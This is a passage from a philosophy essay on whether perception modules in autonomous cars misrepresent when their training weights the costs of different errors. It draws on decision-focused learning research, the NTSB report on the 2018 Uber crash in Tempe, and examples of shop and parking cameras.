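A carmaker that cares only about costs may thus have reason to train for accurate probabilities first and factor in the costs of different errors later. This counts against the idea that wanting to avoid costly errors naturally leads to a module that misrepresents. It doesn't show that accuracy is the module's own standard, because the carmaker values accuracy for the money it saves.

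### Training for the decision alone

Some engineers go further than weighting and train a module by how good the resulting decisions are. The usual method, predict-then-optimise, trains a model to predict unknown quantities accurately and then uses the predictions to choose the best action. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, explains why better predictions need not lead to better decisions. In one example, a traveller chooses between a route that always costs 1 and a route whose cost varies with conditions such as the weather. The line that best fits the data on the second route gives a switching point of 4 on a scale of conditions, when the correct point is about 1. A line that fits the data less well gives nearly the correct point.

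Decision-focused learning replaces prediction error with decision loss, which is the cost of the action chosen using the prediction minus the cost of the best action. Suppose the chance of a pedestrian is 0.05. If the module reports 0.9, it is off by 0.85, but the car stops, as it should, so the decision loss is zero. If the module reports 0.009, it is off by only 0.041, but the car drives on, at an expected cost of 5 instead of the 0.95 for stopping, so the expected decision loss is 4.05.

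Training a module purely in this way doesn't favor a report of 0.05 over one of 0.9, because it selects only for being on the correct side of 1/101, and both reports are on the same side. Unlike with the weighted module, we can't recover *p* from the output. A teleosemanticist should therefore be reluctant to say that the module's function is to report how likely a pedestrian is. Its function looks more like indicating when to stop.

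Pure cases may be uncommon, because decision loss is hard to train on. *PolyStepOR* (2026) notes that in many problems a slight change in a prediction doesn't alter the decision, so the slope of the loss is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent has no direction to follow. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) addresses this by using prediction error to guide early training, then gradually shifting to decision quality. On a historical theory, it matters that some of the resulting network's states first took hold because they made predictions accurate, even if later training kept them because they improved decisions.

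### Scoring a detector by what the car would do

Even engineers who train their detectors in the ordinary way may test them by their effects on driving. Standard scores count a missed car at the far end of a car park the same as one braking just ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed running a planner once on the detector's output and once on the correct list of objects, then measuring how much the plans differ. They showed people scenes on which this score and a standard one disagreed, and people agreed with the new score 79 per cent of the time.

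A detector that lists every object perfectly gets a perfect score on this test, but a detector that misses cars in a nearby car park may get one too. The score also depends on the planner, since, as *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) acknowledges, the same perceptual output may score differently with a different one. If such scores measured accuracy, a detector could become more accurate when someone updated the planner, which is hard to believe. They more plausibly measure how much an error matters.

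In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) measure false alarms by the speed a car would needlessly lose, and misses by the hardest braking they would require. In a standard set of driving scenes, one detection system falsely detected 36,239 cars and another 40,172. But the first system's false alarms tended to last longer, and would have caused a total speed loss of 60,242 metres per second, against 39,955 for the second. Across the systems and scenes they tested, 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

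To calculate any of this, Kaul and colleagues first had to identify the errors, by comparing each system's output with objects that people had marked. The comparison involves some choices. They count an object as missed if the nearest detection is more than two metres away, although a planner might cope well with a detection that is 2.1 metres off. But a harmless phantom still counts as an error, because the consequences of an error play no part in identifying it. The same is true in *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety score because systems that do well on the usual measures may still make errors that lead to severe accidents.

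Other researchers have trained detectors to account for how much an error matters. In *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024) rated the danger to each pedestrian in the training scenes from 0 to 1, based two-thirds on how soon the car could hit them and one-third on their distance from it. They started with a loss that multiplies the log loss by (1 − *s*)², where *s* is the detector's score for a real pedestrian, so that training concentrates on hard cases. For pedestrians with the top rating, they reduced the exponent from 2 to 1, which doubles the loss at a score of 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at 0.9. Two detectors trained this way missed fewer endangered pedestrians and did no worse on the others.

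This resembles the weighted module, but the weight differs between pedestrians, so no single formula turns the scores back into probabilities. If two people look equally like people but one is closer to being hit, the loss penalizes a low score more heavily for that one. The better the detector responds to this difference, the more natural it is to say that its score is partly about danger.

Work from late 2026 moves further from accuracy about objects. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that first scans the road quickly at low resolution. It then inserts imaginary objects into the scene, one at a time, to find where an object would change the planner's action. It rescans at high resolution only those places and the detections on which the current action depends. It chose the same action as a full high-resolution system in about 98 per cent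 of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels.

Pham Cong and colleagues call their goal "decision fidelity". The reduced system succeeds if it does what the full system would have done, whether or not the full system was right. If the full system would have braked for a shadow, the reduced system succeeds by braking too. In places that don't matter to the decision, it keeps the results of the quick look, true or false. But some of its omissions aren't misperceptions. A driver who doesn't check her blind spot on a straight road hasn't misperceived anything there, because she hasn't looked.

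Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, use perception modules only in training. The modules help a driving network learn which parts of an image matter, and the network then drives without them. This improved all six driving networks they tried. In such a car, no separate component needs to output "pedestrian", so if the car brakes for a shadow, there may be no report to call false. Any misrepresentation would have to be in the network's internal states, and we would first have to find out what those represent.

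### False alarms in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how a deployer's weighing of errors can enter after the perceptual stage. On the evening of 18 March, a test car run by Uber's automated-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system did.

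The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her first as a vehicle, then several times as "other" or a vehicle, and later as a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions. Its prediction of her path also depended on the classification. It treated an object classed as "other" as stationary, and it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car.

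At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system classified the woman as a bicycle and placed her fully in the car's path. It then did nothing for one second. Uber designed this pause, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. During the pause, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the human operator took over if necessary. But the operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. When the pause ended, the braking Uber permitted could no longer prevent a collision, so the system, as designed, sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at about 39 miles an hour when it hit the woman.

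The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. It accepted that briefly suppressing an action might be technically reasonable in a system still under development. But it held that the pause reduced safety, particularly because the system would not brake hard just to soften an unavoidable impact. Uber later removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, down from 45.

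The system made a perceptual error when it classified the woman as a vehicle. That label was false whatever anyone wanted from the system. The pause was also a failure, but it was a rule about how to act on the outputs, like the planner's threshold in the car with the probability module, and it didn't make any output false. In effect, Uber had given great weight to avoiding needless hard braking and relied on the operator to handle the misses.

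The crash also shows why interpreting a detector's output as "something to brake for" would often leave out too much. The part of the system that predicted paths needed the correct category for whatever was in the road, because people, bicycles and cars move differently. Classifying a person as a bicycle was therefore a mistake for path prediction, even though the car should have braked the same way for both.

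### Has the content changed?

If training penalizes a miss 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, it rewards an output of 0.84 when *p* = 0.05. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that the function of a network's weights depends on their role in lowering the loss. A teleosemanticist who agrees can argue that the weighted module's output represented risk rather than the probability of a pedestrian, and that it represented the risk accurately. The alarm module's "pedestrian" would likewise mean "worth stopping for", provided training or use selected its threshold too.

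This reply works quite well for the final output, but it makes the content depend on the penalties somebody assigns to errors. Suppose the carmaker discovers that needless stops on motorways cause rear-end collisions, and raises the penalty for a needless stop from 1 to 10. The threshold rises to 1/11, so the car should no longer stop at *p* = 0.05, and driving on now accounts for only 34 per cent of the total risk. The module still outputs 0.84. If its content is risk at the current penalties, the output has become false although neither the street nor the module has changed. The teleosemanticist can answer that the content is risk at the penalties used in training. The output is then still true, but a planner has to recover *p* from it before applying the new penalties.

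Nor does the reply reach far into the network. In terms of log odds, the formula for the best output becomes

ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + ln *w*.

A weight of 100 adds only about 4.6. Many networks add such a constant at their last step, so two modules could be identical except for that number, with one giving probabilities and the other risks. The units that respond to legs or faces would function the same way in both, and there is little reason to think that changing the last number changes what those units represent.

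Someone could instead use Graham's reply to Burge and say that the module has two functions, to report pedestrians and to protect them. A false alarm would then fail at the first while serving the second. The prices give this reply some support. In Burge's story about the rabbit-like animal, each needless run does the animal good. A needless stop costs the carmaker 1 unit and does it no good, although the policy of stopping at low probabilities benefits it overall. The carmaker would prefer a module that missed no more pedestrians and gave half as many false alarms. So it has reason to treat false alarms as failures that it tolerates, even though it would be foolish to eliminate them by accepting more misses.

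Burge would not need a second practical function. If the module perceives, and its state represents a pedestrian where there is none, the state is inaccurate, even if the money it saves may excuse the engineers. He could also deny that the error is perceptual. The alarm module may contain an accurate estimate of how likely a pedestrian is, followed by a threshold for triggering the brakes. The three modules might then perceive the street equally well and differ only in what they do next.

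On the deployment view, which alarms are errors depends on what the carmaker specified. If "pedestrian" was supposed to mark pedestrians, 95 of the hundred alarms are errors, but none are if the output was supposed to appear whenever stopping is the better bet.

The most sceptical reply, that there was never an accuracy norm, underrates what different losses have in common. The sceptic argues that every loss only expresses the deployer's weighting of errors, and that the unweighted loss is just the case where both kinds of error count equally. But for any positive weight, the best output under the log loss lets us recover *p*, so every such weighting rewards the same sensitivity to whether a pedestrian is there. The carmaker's weights determine how the module should express that sensitivity, and they can affect how well it learns, but they don't change what it has to be sensitive to.

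The sceptic has a better case against a module trained purely on decisions, since its loss is the same for outputs of 0.05 and 0.9. Even if such a module has the function of indicating when stopping is worthwhile, what counts as worthwhile depends on how the carmaker weights different errors. This standard is therefore much closer to the deployer's aims than a standard of accuracy about pedestrians would be.

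### Whose costs count?

An animal that flees when there is no threat wastes its own energy, but it also benefits if the habit saves its life. A perception module is neither helped nor harmed by its useful errors. The deployer benefits from them, and people who never chose the system may be harmed.

Suppose a shop installs cameras that flag suspected shoplifters for a guard to stop. The owner counts a missed theft as a loss of 50 and a needless stop as a loss of 1, for the guard's time. On these figures, the shop should flag anyone whose chance of being a thief is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent, so it should flag a customer with a 5 per cent chance. But if being stopped and searched in public is a loss of 20 to an innocent customer, the total loss from a needless stop is 21. The threshold then rises to 21/71, or about 30 per cent, and the shop should not flag her.

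The choice of module affects how easily anyone can notice this. If the module reports a probability, the guard sees "0.05", and an inspector can ask why the shop acts on such a low number. For the same customer, a weighted module using the owner's prices would show "0.72", and an alarm module would show "shoplifter". The underlying estimate may be the same in all three cases, but a guard who takes 0.72 for a probability will treat the customer very differently from one who knows the alert is probably a false alarm.

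Whichever module the shop uses, she can complain that it ignored how the stop would harm her. If the output was "shoplifter", she can also complain that it was false. The owner might answer that the label only ever meant "worth checking". That answer is believable if the guard treats every flag as a reason to look again. It is much less believable if the shop bans people because of a flag or passes the flags to the police as records of theft, since the shop is then using the output as an accusation.

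The shop would still rather have fewer false flags, because each one wastes the guard's time. But some deployers may profit from false reports. A company might run parking cameras for a city and keep part of every fine. If a camera misreads a number plate and the wrong driver pays without checking, the company earns money because the reading was false, much as Burge's animal gets fitter because it fled a danger that wasn't there.

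If the company's desire for revenue sets the standard, the misreading is not a failure, but it is one if the standard is the city's aim of fining the right people. On Burge's view, if the camera system perceives, the misreading is an error whatever the company or the city wants. The same is true on the training view, if training gave the system the function of reading plates. The driver could also appeal to the city's purpose, but on either of these views she would only need to show that the number the system output was not the one on her car.
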